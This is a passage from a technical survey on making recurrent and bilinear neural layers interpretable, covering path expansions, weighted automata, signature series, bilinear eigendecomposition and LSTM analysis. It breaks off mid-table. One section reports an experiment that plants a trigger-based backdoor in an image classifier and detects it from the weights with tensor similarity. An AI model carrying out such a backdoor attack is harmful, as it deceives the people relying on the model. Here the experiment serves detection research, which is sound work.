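A path expansion can include the gates, and for some layers it then holds exactly for every text, with no values recorded from a run. The cost is the number of terms. Suppose the decay at each token is 0.5 + 0.4x, where x measures some feature of that token. If the next token has the feature value y, the share of the state that survives both tokens is

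(0.5 + 0.4x)(0.5 + 0.4y) = 0.25 + 0.2x + 0.2y + 0.16xy

This share is a single number when the gates are fixed, but here it has four terms, the last of which depends on both tokens jointly. Each further token doubles the count, so n tokens give 2ⁿ terms, or 1,024 for ten tokens and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

Real gates are not linear in the token's features, but polynomial gates, which can be multiplied out, work almost as well. In *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers*, Cohen-Karlik, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer Mamba with polynomials in place of the softplus and the exponential in its decay. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 26.42, against 25.73 for the original. With these replacements, the recurrence computes a polynomial in its inputs whose degree grows with the length of the text. Linear attention, which has no decay, computes a polynomial of degree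 3 regardless of length.

### One matrix for each symbol

The terms multiply because the expansion splits each gate into parts. A model with a small vocabulary can avoid the split by storing a complete transition for every symbol. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, built a recurrent network of this kind, the ISAN, to be easy to interpret:

h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t−1} + b_{x_t}, logits_t = R h_t + c

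Each character x has its own matrix W_x and its own bias vector b_x, and nothing else in the network is nonlinear until the final softmax. Unrolling the recurrence gives the contribution of the character at position s to the logits at position t:

κ_{s,t} = R W_{x_t} ⋯ W_{x_{s+1}} b_{x_s}

This has the same form as a term of the gates-fixed expansion, but every factor is a stored weight, so the formula stays correct when the text changes. Replacing a character in the middle changes the contributions of all earlier characters, and swapping one matrix in the product gives their new values. Cutting off the start of the text removes the deleted characters' terms and leaves the others unchanged, because the contribution of the character at position s does not depend on anything before s.

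After "annual reve", for example, the network predicts "n", for "revenue". The contributions of the characters in "reve" alone favour "r", for "reverse", but those from "annual" change the prediction to "n". Foerster and colleagues also summed contributions over whole words and showed that "was" and "higher" both strongly influence the letters of a following "than". The shortest terms reproduce simple statistics. The constant c alone gives roughly the overall frequency of each character, and adding R b_x gives roughly the frequencies of what follows x, as the direct path does in a transformer.

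Foerster and colleagues fully reverse-engineered an ISAN only on a toy task. A network with 35 state dimensions read two kinds of brackets and had to report how deeply each kind was nested, from 0 to 5, one step late. Since the update has no nonlinearity tied to particular coordinates, they could change the basis of the state. They found one that uses only 24 of the 35 dimensions and in which every state contains exactly four ones. Two ones mark the current counts, and the other two mark the previous counts, which are the output. The matrix for "[" moves the marker for its count up one place, leaves the other count unchanged, and copies the current counts into the output part.

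The ISAN kept up with the LSTM at predicting text in only one setting. The table gives prediction error in bits per character, except in the third row, which uses bits per pair of characters.

| Test | ISAN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, 80,000 parameters | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Wikipedia text, 1.28 million parameters | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| The same text in character pairs, 1.3 million parameters | 3.55 | 3.4 |
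| Billion Word Benchmark, 41 to 44 million parameters | 1.36 | 1.1 |

A linear network with the same matrix for every character reached only 3.1 bits on the Wikipedia text, so nearly all of the ISAN's ability comes from switching matrices according to the character.

The third row points to the main weakness. More symbols mean more matrices, so with a fixed number of parameters, each matrix has to be smaller. The Wikipedia model has 216 state dimensions and 27 characters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single small layer with matrices of that size would need 2.3 billion parameters.

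Current recurrent layers compute their transitions from the token's vector, so they don't have to store them. In the first layer of xLSTM 7B, which has no convolution, that vector depends only on the token. Each vocabulary item then has one fixed forget gate per head, one key and one value, which can all be tabulated from the weights. From the second layer on, the vector also depends on the preceding text, so there is no finite list of symbols to tabulate.

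### Sums over automaton paths

Sums of this kind appear in the older theory of weighted finite automata. A weighted finite automaton has a finite set of states, and each transition between states has a weight that depends on the symbol being read. The score of a path is the product of its weights, and the score of a string is the sum of the scores of all paths for that string.

Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Recurrences*, show that a simple gated network is such an automaton with two states. A path begins in the first state and can wait there at no cost. At some symbol x it moves to the second state with weight μ(x), and from then on every symbol multiplies the score by φ(x). With the inputs 2, 1 and 3 and the decays 0.5 and 0.8 from the earlier three-token example, there are three paths:

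- moving at the first token: 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8
- moving at the second token: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8
- moving at the third token: 3

They sum to 4.6, the final state of the recurrence. The move is the write, μ is what the token writes, and φ is the decay.

There are only three paths because φ is a single weight. Writing out a decay of 0.5 + 0.4x gives the second state two parallel loops, with weights 0.5 and 0.4x, and the number of paths doubles at every token. The sum still takes little compute, because the standard method keeps one running total for each state and updates it at each token, which is what the recurrence does.

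Peng, Schwartz and colleagues call a recurrence rational if an automaton of this kind can reproduce each coordinate of its state. They prove that the ISAN is rational, as are single-layer networks whose gates read only the current symbol, such as the simple recurrent unit (SRU). Networks whose gates read a window of K symbols are also rational, but the number of automaton states grows like 2V^(K−1) for a vocabulary of size V, and they describe this result as more conceptual than practical. With a window of four, the usual width of Mamba's convolution, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each coordinate would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ states. They hypothesise but do not prove that the LSTM and the GRU, whose gates read the previous state, are not rational.

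The automaton view suggests a way to explain each coordinate with a single term. Peng, Schwartz and colleagues replaced the sum over paths with a maximum and the products with sums, so that the highest-scoring path alone determines the coordinate's value. In the two-state case, one can trace that path back to the one token that wrote the value. On a small newspaper corpus, perplexity rose from 65.2 to 66.9 in three-layer models and from 69.2 to 71.7 in smaller two-layer ones. Part of that increase may have another cause, because the version with the maximum also computed its inputs differently.

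Newer results go the other way, from automata to networks. In the RWKV-7 paper, Peng and colleagues proved that four layers can recognise any regular language, meaning any set of strings that an unweighted finite automaton can pick out. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to weighted automata, which four layers of either RWKV-7 or DeltaNet can compute. Mamba belongs to a class of models that probably cannot. In training experiments on multiplying long sequences of 3 × 3 matrices, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet were close to perfect on lengths seen in training, while Mamba did poorly when the arithmetic was modular. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they do not provide an automaton for an RWKV-7 trained on text.

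### The signature of a gate path

For layers that read vectors instead of symbols, the most developed theory treats the text as a continuous path. Muca Cirone, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Selective State-Space Models*, write the recurrence as a linear controlled differential equation, in which the change in the state Z depends on the changes in two other quantities:

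dZ = Σ_i A_i Z dω^i + B dξ

The path ξ accumulates what the tokens write, and ω accumulates the gates. The matrices A_i and B are fixed weights. Mamba fits this form if its softplus is replaced with a ReLU and its step sizes become very small. Each channel then has its own gate path, which rises at every token by that token's step size.

The solution is a series whose terms measure the shape of ω. For a word such as "12", made of channel numbers, the corresponding term is an iterated integral:

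Sig¹² = ∫∫ dω¹(u₁) dω²(u₂), taken over all times u₁ < u₂

Sig¹² measures how much channel 1 moved before channel 2 did. Suppose channel 1 rises by one unit and channel 2 then rises by one unit. Sig¹, Sig² and Sig¹² all equal 1, and Sig²¹ equals 0. If channel 2 rises first, the values of Sig¹² and Sig²¹ swap. The signature of the path is the collection of these integrals for all words of every length.

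Whatever enters the state at time s has been multiplied by time t by

I + Σ_i A_i Sigⁱ + Σ_i Σ_j A_j A_i Sigⁱʲ + …

where the integrals run from s to t. This comes closer to the transformer's path expansion than anything else in this field. The matrix products contain only weights, the signature contains only the text's effect on the gates, and nothing inside the recurrence is frozen. However, the series expands what the gates do to the state and not how the layer computes them. The step size remains a nonlinear function of the residual stream, and in a deep network, that stream contains the results of the series in earlier layers.

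### What diagonal transitions lose

Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so A_jA_i equals A_iA_j. This gives the terms for "12" and "21" the same coefficient, so only their sum matters. That sum equals Sig¹ times Sig², which does not depend on the order of events. The whole series adds up to an ordinary exponential of the total change in ω, which is the exponential of the summed step sizes. Listing the signature terms for a single Mamba layer therefore gives no information beyond the log-decay sum.

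The same simplification limits what the layer can compute. Muca Cirone and colleagues prove that with dense matrices, the weight on a past token can approximate any continuous function of the gate path since that token as closely as desired, while with diagonal matrices it can depend only on the path's total change. They tested the difference on a task in which the model reads permutations of five objects and must output their combined effect. A dense linear layer exceeded 90 percent accuracy with one block at every length tested, up to 20 permutations. Mamba, S4 and a transformer needed more blocks as the sequences grew, and none reached 90 percent at length 20 with four blocks.

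Dense matrices take too much computation for large models. *Structured Linear CDEs* (Walker, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies three kinds of matrix that take less and keep the full range: block-diagonal matrices, random sparse matrices, and products of a diagonal matrix with a fixed matrix of plus and minus ones. With 64 state dimensions, an update takes on the order of 262,000 operations for dense matrices, 16,000 for blocks of size four and 4,000 for diagonal matrices. Block-diagonal matrices also look the easiest to interpret, because the product along any word keeps the same block structure. But the proof requires the blocks to grow with the state, so it doesn't establish full range at size four. Similarly, the theorem the paper cites for delta-rule matrices, which are a diagonal plus a low-rank part, lets the rank grow without limit, while the low-rank part of each Gated DeltaNet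 update has rank one.

How much order matters in a delta-rule layer can be read from its keys. For two erasing steps with β = 1 and unit keys k and k′, the difference between the two orders is

(k · k′)(k k′ᵀ − k′ kᵀ)

This difference is zero when the keys are orthogonal or parallel, so order matters only when they partly overlap. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues, 2026) uses differences of this kind, called commutators, to bound the error of layers that ignore order. If ε < 1 measures the total size of the transitions over a short stretch of text, the error with k such layers scales as ε to the power 2ᵏ. With ε = 0.1, the error is 0.01 for one layer, 0.0001 for two and 10⁻⁸ for three, up to a constant. A deep Mamba can therefore track order quite well, but the information about order lies in paths that cross several layers, so it can't be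 seen in a single layer's series. The state in the paper's construction can also grow exponentially with the sequence length T when the answers must be exact.

### Can such a series be made readable?

The obvious remedy is to truncate the series. Signature terms for words of length k are at most Lᵏ/k!, where L is the length of the gate path, so the terms for long words eventually become negligible. How soon depends on how much the layer has forgotten. If half of a stored value survives, the series for the decay gives 0.55 after the second-order term and 0.49 after the third. If only 16.5 percent survives, as in the earlier example with a log decay of 1.8, the second-order sum is 0.82, and it takes until the sixth-order term to get within 0.01 of the true value. Tokens that the layer has almost completely forgotten need the most terms, but one can leave those tokens out.

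The number of terms also depends on the starting point. If most tokens have a decay of exactly 0.9 and we write each decay as 0.9(1 + e_t), only tokens with an unusual gate produce extra terms, so three boundary tokens among a hundred give 8 terms instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Jiang and Zhang's finding that Mamba's step sizes peak at newlines and at the start marker makes this kind of sparsity plausible for some channels. But small deviations add up. If the other tokens have a decay of 0.89 instead of 0.9, ignoring the difference over 100 tokens overstates what survives by a factor of about three.

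Some computations also depend on interactions among many tokens. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues had small models read 20 random bits and report the length of the current run of ones, which depends on a product over all the recent bits. One selective layer with 35 parameters reached 84.8 percent accuracy, while four attention layers with 380 parameters reached 55.8 percent. A series cut off at pairs of tokens would not capture what the selective layer does on this task.

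Low rank compresses the series without making it easier to read. In *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019) study networks whose new state is bilinear in the input and the old state, and prove that on discrete symbols they are equivalent to weighted automata. For input vectors with d coordinates, the output after k tokens is a sum over all dᵏ sequences of coordinates. With 10 coordinates and 20 tokens, that is 10²⁰ terms, yet a five-state network with a single output fixes all their coefficients with 260 numbers. Those numbers are the network's weights, so the compressed series is the original recurrence. Rank is more useful as a measurement. If the coefficients are arranged in a table with beginnings of sequences as rows and continuations as columns, the table's rank equals the smallest number of states that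 could compute the same function. This would expose unused dimensions like the 11 in the bracket-counting ISAN.

Grouping tokens by symbol or class is the most promising option for scalar decays. If the feature x in the opening example is always 0 or 1, the product over any stretch of text is 0.5ᵃ × 0.9ᵇ, where a and b count the two kinds of token, and this single term replaces all 2ⁿ terms. With matrices that do not commute, the order of the classes also matters, so one must keep a separate product for each sequence of classes that occurs, as the ISAN does for words.

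The ISAN is also the clearest case of using such an expansion to interpret a trained language model, although that model has only one layer, 27 symbols and 1.27 million parameters. The contributions of earlier characters faded quickly over the first ten or so characters and more slowly after that. Extending the history beyond ten characters hardly improved the model's predictions, so a short list of terms explained most of what it did. Peng, Schwartz and colleagues used automata to design new networks, and Muca Cirone and colleagues used the signature to prove what a layer can compute, but neither group interpreted individual terms from a trained language model.

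## How do bilinear layers stay analysable, and does that carry over to recurrence?

A bilinear layer multiplies two linear projections of its input elementwise and applies no other nonlinearity. Each output is therefore a weighted sum of products of input pairs, with coefficients that depend only on the layer's weights. Transformers can use bilinear layers in place of ordinary MLP layers with little loss in performance. A recurrent layer stays analysable when this multiplication is applied once, to the output, but not when it is applied to the state at every token.

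### From weights to eigenvectors

Many current transformers have a gated MLP layer called SwiGLU, which multiplies one projection of the input by the SiLU of another. Dropping the SiLU leaves a bilinear layer:

g(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Let w_a and v_a be row a of W and V. Before the output matrix P, coordinate a of the layer is

(w_a · x)(v_a · x) = Σ_i Σ_j B_aij x_i x_j, with B_aij = w_ai v_aj

The numbers B_aij form a third-order tensor, a table with one index for the output and two for the inputs. To study one output direction u, such as the direction that raises the logit of a particular token, we collapse the tensor into a matrix:

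u · g(x) = xᵀ Q x, with Q = Σ_a (Pᵀu)_a w_a v_aᵀ

The same x stands on both sides of Q, so only the symmetric part, (Q + Qᵀ)/2, affects the output. The remainder always cancels. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_n and perpendicular eigenvectors e_n, which turn the output into a weighted sum of squares:

u · g(x) = Σ_n λ_n (e_n · x)²

For example, a layer that computes x_1 x_2 has two nonzero eigenvalues, 1/2 and −1/2, and its output is

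x_1 x_2 = (x_1 + x_2)²/4 − (x_1 − x_2)²/4

If only one input is active, the two squares cancel. If both are active and equal, only the first square remains, so the layer behaves like a logical AND. Adding an input coordinate that always equals 1 lets the same form include linear terms and constants.

### Bilinear layers in the transformer expansion

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using this algebra to fill the largest gap in the transformer circuits framework, its omission of MLP layers. In a one-layer transformer, the vector that enters the MLP layer is a sum of the embedding c_0 and the head outputs c_1 to c_H. The MLP layer's effect along u is then

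Σ_p Σ_r c_pᵀ Q c_r

Each term pairs two routes into the layer, where a route is either the embedding or an attention head. With 12 heads there are 13 routes and so 169 terms, or 91 after merging terms that differ only in the order of the pair. A term for two heads shows how a token read by one head and a token read by the other jointly affect a logit. Getting the attention patterns still requires running the model, and Sharkey's formula leaves out normalisation.

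Any activation function can be treated as a multiplier on a linear signal, as the gates-fixed expansion does with the SiLU. Sharkey points out that this is circular as an explanation, because finding the multiplier for an ordinary activation requires running the layer. In a bilinear layer, the multiplier is Wx, a linear function of the input, so it splits into contributions from earlier layers, as the signal it multiplies does.

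### What the eigenvectors show in trained models

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) first tested the method on small classifiers of handwritten digits. They computed the eigenvectors for each digit's output and displayed them as images. For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom curve. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues are sizeable. The top eigenvectors of models trained from different random starts have cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In a preliminary study, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1 percent accuracy.

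The eigenvectors also revealed a flaw in models trained without added noise. Some of them put weight on pixels near the image's edge, which are rarely active. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to build masks, without running the model, that made it misread digits. This is stronger evidence than pictures of the eigenvectors alone, because it shows that the eigenvectors influence the model's answers.

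The language experiment used a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. A layer in the middle of a deep model has no obvious output directions, so these came from sparse autoencoders. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and promotes words such as "good". Its largest interactions pair a negation feature with a feature for negative sentiment, and neither has much effect alone. As in the AND example, the feature's interaction matrix has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). The two corresponding eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66.

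Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also report averages over many features in models of up to 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector predicted a feature's activity with an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. But these figures depend heavily on the autoencoder. Training one 16 times as long raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed. The simple structure therefore depends partly on the choice of features, not only on the layer's weights.

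### Stacks of bilinear layers

Each bilinear layer multiplies pairs of its inputs, so a stack of L layers computes a polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg extended the eigenvector method to such stacks by treating each eigenvector of one layer as an output direction of the layer below. The decomposition is exact, but the number of eigenvectors grows quickly with depth. In a model 300 dimensions wide, each output has 300 eigenvectors in the top layer, 90,000 in the next and 27 million in the third. They doubt that the method alone would be useful for realistic models.

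*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth by keeping the layers separate and choosing better coordinates between them. Its algorithm measures how much each direction between two layers matters to the whole network's function, then discards the least important directions. In a three-layer classifier of house numbers from street photographs, it removed about 70 percent of the dimensions without reducing accuracy. The effective number of dimensions between layers was 2 to 13, compared with 83 to 229 when each layer was decomposed separately.

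The diagonalised weights showed that most of the multiplication between features happened in the last layer. In the first two layers, about 90 percent of the norm of the interaction matrices came from pairs that include the constant input, which amounts to adding features together. In Dooms and colleagues' results, the network is 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one at every depth (85.4 against 87.3 percent with three layers, for example), although they describe the two as equally accurate.

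### Bilinear attention and a test for equal functions

Making a whole transformer polynomial also requires replacing the softmax in attention. Bilinear attention multiplies two scores, each with its own QK matrix:

a_ij = (x_iᵀ W_QK x_j)(x_iᵀ W′_QK x_j)

Multiplying by the value gives a polynomial of degree 5, so the expansion needs no recorded attention patterns. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use this property to compare networks by their weights. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine similarity between two networks' complete tensors:

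sim(F, G) = ⟨F, G⟩ / (‖F‖ ‖G‖), with ⟨F, G⟩ = E[F(x) · G(x)]

The expectation is over normally distributed inputs, but a formula gives its exact value from the weights. The calculation proceeds one layer at a time, without building the full tensor. The similarity equals 1 only if one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's, regardless of how their weights are arranged.

In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a small black diamond to 10 percent of the training images and labelling those images "9". The trigger worked 96 percent of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 percent. To see which measures detected the change, they took the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period, before or after the attack, and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints from different periods.

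| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The last measure requires knowing the trigger in advance. Tensor similarity needs a checkpoint from before the attack but no images. It shows which output changed, but not what the trigger is.

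Tensor similarity also detected changes during training. When the digit 9 was removed from a classifier's training data, the classifier lost the ability to recognise it, and the similarity for that output dropped. It recovered once the digit was restored. In a model that learned addition modulo 113, the measure showed that the weights were still reorganising after accuracy on unseen sums had jumped to its maximum. In a two-layer, attention-only language model with 2.9 million parameters, it divided training into distinct phases, while other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

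Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown detection more thoroughly than attribution to particular components. As a next step, they suggest computing the similarity between individual paths through a deep bilinear transformer. The choice of random inputs also matters, because ordinary text occupies a small part of the space those inputs cover. A change that is large by this measure could make little difference on text, and a small one could make a large difference.

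### What bilinear transformers cost

In small language models, Pearce and colleagues found that SwiGLU needed 6 percent less training data than a bilinear layer to reach the same loss. With equal training time, their losses were nearly identical, at 1.336 and 1.337. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text until they reached the same loss. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference. Bilinear attention did slightly worse, and the fully bilinear variant needed about 4 percent more data.

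Riggs gives several caveats for that figure. Bilinear attention added about 10 percent more parameters. Softmax attention ran much faster because its code was optimised, but he treated the two as equally fast per step. He also normalised the queries and keys, which is not a polynomial operation. In smaller models the bilinear variants did much worse, perhaps because the training settings had been tuned for softmax attention at that size. Overall, he estimates that bilinear attention is between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better than softmax attention.

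An existing model may not need retraining from scratch to become bilinear. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually flattened the sigmoid inside its SiLU to a constant, which makes the gate linear. After 400 million tokens of further training, the loss was about 0.05 higher than for a copy trained on the same data with its SiLU intact.

Exact algebra has not made these models easy to understand. Riggs expects sorting a bilinear transformer's terms by degree to fail because the number of terms grows exponentially. Later in 2026 he reported that reverse-engineering a language task in such a network was still very hard, and that he could not yet interpret one the size of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. In *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) found only a handful of studies that analyse this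 kind of structure in language models.

### Counting degrees in recurrent layers

Bilinear attention can itself run as a recurrent layer. The product of two dot products equals a single dot product between longer vectors, which contain every product of a coordinate from one vector with a coordinate from the other. If k_t ⊗ k′_t is this longer vector for a token's two keys, the state is

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t (k_t ⊗ k′_t)ᵀ

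This is linear attention with a larger key. Riggs uses the same identity to show that the computation can grow only linearly with the length of the text. This requires a large state. Keys with 128 coordinates combine into a key with 16,384, so a head with 128 value coordinates stores about 2.1 million numbers.

Because the state has no decay, the degree stays at 5 for a text of any length. The table gives the highest degree over L tokens for layers whose queries, keys, values and gates are all linear functions of the token vectors.

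| Layer | Degree |
|---|---|
| Time-invariant layer | 1 |
| Bilinear layer, for comparison | 2 |
| Linear attention | 3 |
| Linear attention with an output gate | 4 |
| Bilinear attention | 5 |
| Linear attention with input-dependent decay | L + 2 |
| Delta rule with a fixed erasure strength | 2L + 1 |

Linear attention has degree 3 because each term multiplies a query, a key and a value. A decay that is linear in the token adds one factor for every token after the source, up to and including the reader. The term for the first of L tokens therefore has L − 1 extra factors, which brings its degree to L + 2. (Cohen-Karlik and colleagues give the degree as L + 3, but their formula multiplies out to L + 2.) The delta rule adds two factors per token, because each erasing matrix contains the key twice. Mamba's actual decay is the exponential of a softplus, which is not a polynomial.

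Cohen-Karlik and colleagues interpret the degree as the number of tokens that can take part in one interaction. Stacking linear attention layers multiplies their degrees, so N layers reach 3ᴺ. It would take at least seven linear attention layers to match one layer with input-dependent decay on 1,000 tokens. High degree is therefore useful to the model, but it makes the terms harder to list.

An output gate leads to almost the same algebra as a bilinear layer. With a linear gate W_g x_i and no decay, token j contributes to output direction u at position i

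(x_iᵀ W_QK x_j)(x_iᵀ M_u x_j), with M_u = W_gᵀ diag(W_Oᵀu) W_V

This has the same form as the weight in bilinear attention, a product of two bilinear scores. The matrix M_u pairs the current token with a past one, so it is generally not symmetric, and a singular value decomposition suits it better than an eigendecomposition. The singular vectors with the largest singular values would show which features of the current token let through which stored features. The output gates of Mamba and Gated DeltaNet use SiLU, so one could try to make them linear with the gradual training that Pearce and colleagues applied to TinyLlama.

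A gate on the state multiplies the result of all the earlier gates, so the recurrence resembles a stack with one layer per token. Both can produce polynomials of high degree, since ten bilinear layers already reach degree 1,024. But a stack's depth is fixed when the model is built, whereas a recurrence computes a different polynomial for each text length, and the longest terms of that polynomial involve every token.

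### A recurrent model built for analysis

The degree count suggests a design with linear queries, keys and values, a linear output gate, bilinear MLP layers, and a decay that is fixed after training. This decay multiplies each term by a known function of distance and doesn't raise the degree. The design could also include a linear write gate, which acts once per stored token and raises the degree from 4 to 5.

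The write gate may be worth the extra polynomial degree it adds. When Cohen-Karlik and colleagues removed the step size from the write in their 12-layer Mamba, perplexity rose from 25.73 to 29.49, a much larger increase than polynomial decay alone caused. Making both changes raised it to 31.12. A transformer of similar size scored 28.31. These models pass the step size through a softplus, so a linear write gate might work less well.

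With this design, a layer can't forget based on content. For example, it could not clear its state at the end of a paragraph, or keep a name while discarding filler. Gated DeltaNet's retrieval tests showed that recall can suffer badly without any decay, but they did not include a fixed decay, which might hurt recall less.

A second design keeps input-dependent transitions but makes them linear in the input. Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied the update

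h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1}, with A(x) = Σ_k x_k W_k

where each input coordinate x_k has its own matrix W_k. If the inputs are one-hot vectors, this is an input switched affine network without the added bias. The update has no additive term, so multiplying the state by a number at one step multiplies every later state by the same number. The state can therefore be rescaled during a run to keep it from exploding or vanishing, without disturbing the algebra.

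They proved that this recurrence can simulate any finite automaton, then trained models on sequences of up to 10 inputs and tested them on sequences of 500. In the table, a score of 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect. The tasks are addition modulo 25, a randomly generated automaton with 25 states, and mixed arithmetic modulo 25. The second column gives the number of transition weights for 256 state dimensions and 256 input dimensions.

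| Model | Transition weights | Addition | Random automaton | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full bilinear | 16.8 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blocks of 64 | 4.2 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Blocks of 2 | 131,000 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Diagonal | 66,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| LSTM | – | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Mamba, two layers | – | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The full model's main drawback is its size. At a width of 2,048, which is modest for a language model, a single recurrence would need about 8.6 billion weights. Smaller blocks remove most of these weights, but the model then fails the harder tasks. Despite its size, the full model needed no more training examples than the LSTM.

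Listing the terms of a bilinear recurrence is hopeless for long texts, but a measure like tensor similarity carries over easily. Take two such networks with matrices W_k and W′_k and states h_t and h′_t, and give both the same independent normal inputs. The table of expected products between their states, G_t = E[h_t h′_tᵀ], then follows

G_t = Σ_k W_k G_{t−1} W′_kᵀ

The calculation is exact, and the compute it needs grows linearly with the length of the text. Like tensor similarity in transformers, it would show whether two recurrences compute the same function, but not how they compute it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did not test recurrent models, and Ebrahimi and Memisevic did not test language models, so we do not yet know how well a recurrence of this kind would predict text.

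## Why do recurrences that are nonlinear in their own state resist path expansion?

In an input-gated layer such as Mamba-2, the inputs alone determine every multiplier on the state, so the state splits into one term for each past token. When a recurrence is nonlinear in its own state, a token's effect also depends on what other tokens have left there. The simplest example has a single number as its state:

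h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t)

From an initial state of zero, the inputs 1 and 1 give h_1 = 0.762 and h_2 = 0.987. With only the first input, the final state is 0.909, and with only the second it is 0.762. These two states sum to 1.671, which is more than a tanh can output. Deleting each input from the full run gives different contributions, since the final state falls by 0.226 without the first input and by 0.078 without the second. Either input nearly saturates the tanh by itself, so each can largely replace the other.

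### Gates that read the state

The older gated networks add a second kind of nonlinearity. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, write the update of the GRU as

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ u_t, with z_t = σ(W x_t + U h_{t−1})

where σ is the sigmoid and u_t is the new content, which also depends on the old state. Suppose that for some token and some coordinate, the gate is σ(2 − 4h). An old state of 0.5 then gives a gate of 0.5 and leaves 0.25. An old state of 1 gives a gate of 0.12 and leaves 0.12. Doubling the old state has roughly halved what survives, whereas under the delta rule what survives would double too.

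The LSTM has a memory cell c and an output h:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t, h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

All three gates and the new content c̃_t read h_{t−1} as well as x_t. The sLSTM cell of xLSTM has the same feedback.

One can still record every gate and activation on one text and unroll the recurrence with those values frozen. But unlike in an input-gated layer, editing the state changes the next step's gates, so the frozen expansion can fail even when no token has changed.

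### The LSTM cell as a weighted sum

Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, unrolled the LSTM's memory cell alone:

c_t = Σ_j w_tj ⊙ c̃_j, with w_tj = i_j ⊙ f_{j+1} ⊙ ⋯ ⊙ f_t

This formula holds exactly for every text and resembles the unrolled form of Mamba. However, c̃_j depends on h_{j−1}, and therefore on all earlier tokens, so it can't be attributed to token j alone.

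Levy and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing the connections one group at a time and training each version on several language tasks. The table gives perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a small newspaper corpus, for two model sizes.

| Version | What still reads the previous output | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | gates and content | 83.9 | 78.8 |
| Content from the current token only | gates | 80.5 | 76.0 |
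| The same, without an output gate | input and forget gates | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| Content and gates from the current token only | nothing | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| No gates | content | 140.9 | 126.1 |

The second version makes each content vector a function of one token, so every term in the sum has a single source token. This removes half of the difficulty. This version also predicts text better than the full LSTM, even though its settings were tuned for the full LSTM.

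The weights also depend on the state. The forget gate at token 10 takes h_9 as input, which depends on c_9, which is itself a weighted sum whose weights contain the earlier gates. The logarithm of the total decay still splits into one term per step, as in Mamba-2, but the term for step 10 no longer depends on token 10 alone. Unlike a first-layer Mamba-2 gate, an LSTM gate has no finite list of token effects, because the same token can open it after one history and close it after another.

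Levy and colleagues note that, unlike attention weights, these weights are vectors, can only shrink with time, and need not sum to one. For circuit analysis, it matters more that no QK matrix explains w_tj.

The fourth version in the table avoids this problem because it is an input-gated layer. Its perplexity is 2.8 points worse than the second version's in the medium model and 6.9 points worse in the large one. On this corpus, the gates clearly worked better when they depended on the state, although Levy and colleagues call the drop in performance from this last step modest.

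### A function that no finite automaton computes

Peng, Schwartz and colleagues defined rational recurrences as those that weighted finite automata can reproduce, and conjectured that neither the LSTM nor the GRU is rational. Merrill and colleagues (2020) studied saturated networks, in which the weights grow without limit until every sigmoid outputs 0 or 1 and every tanh outputs −1 or 1, and showed that the saturated GRU is rational but the saturated LSTM is not.

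Their proof uses a counter that goes up by one at each "a" and down by one at each "b", but never below zero. Each cell in the table shows the counter's value after the row's beginning followed by the column's continuation.

| | nothing | b | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| **nothing** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **a** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **aa** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **aaa** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

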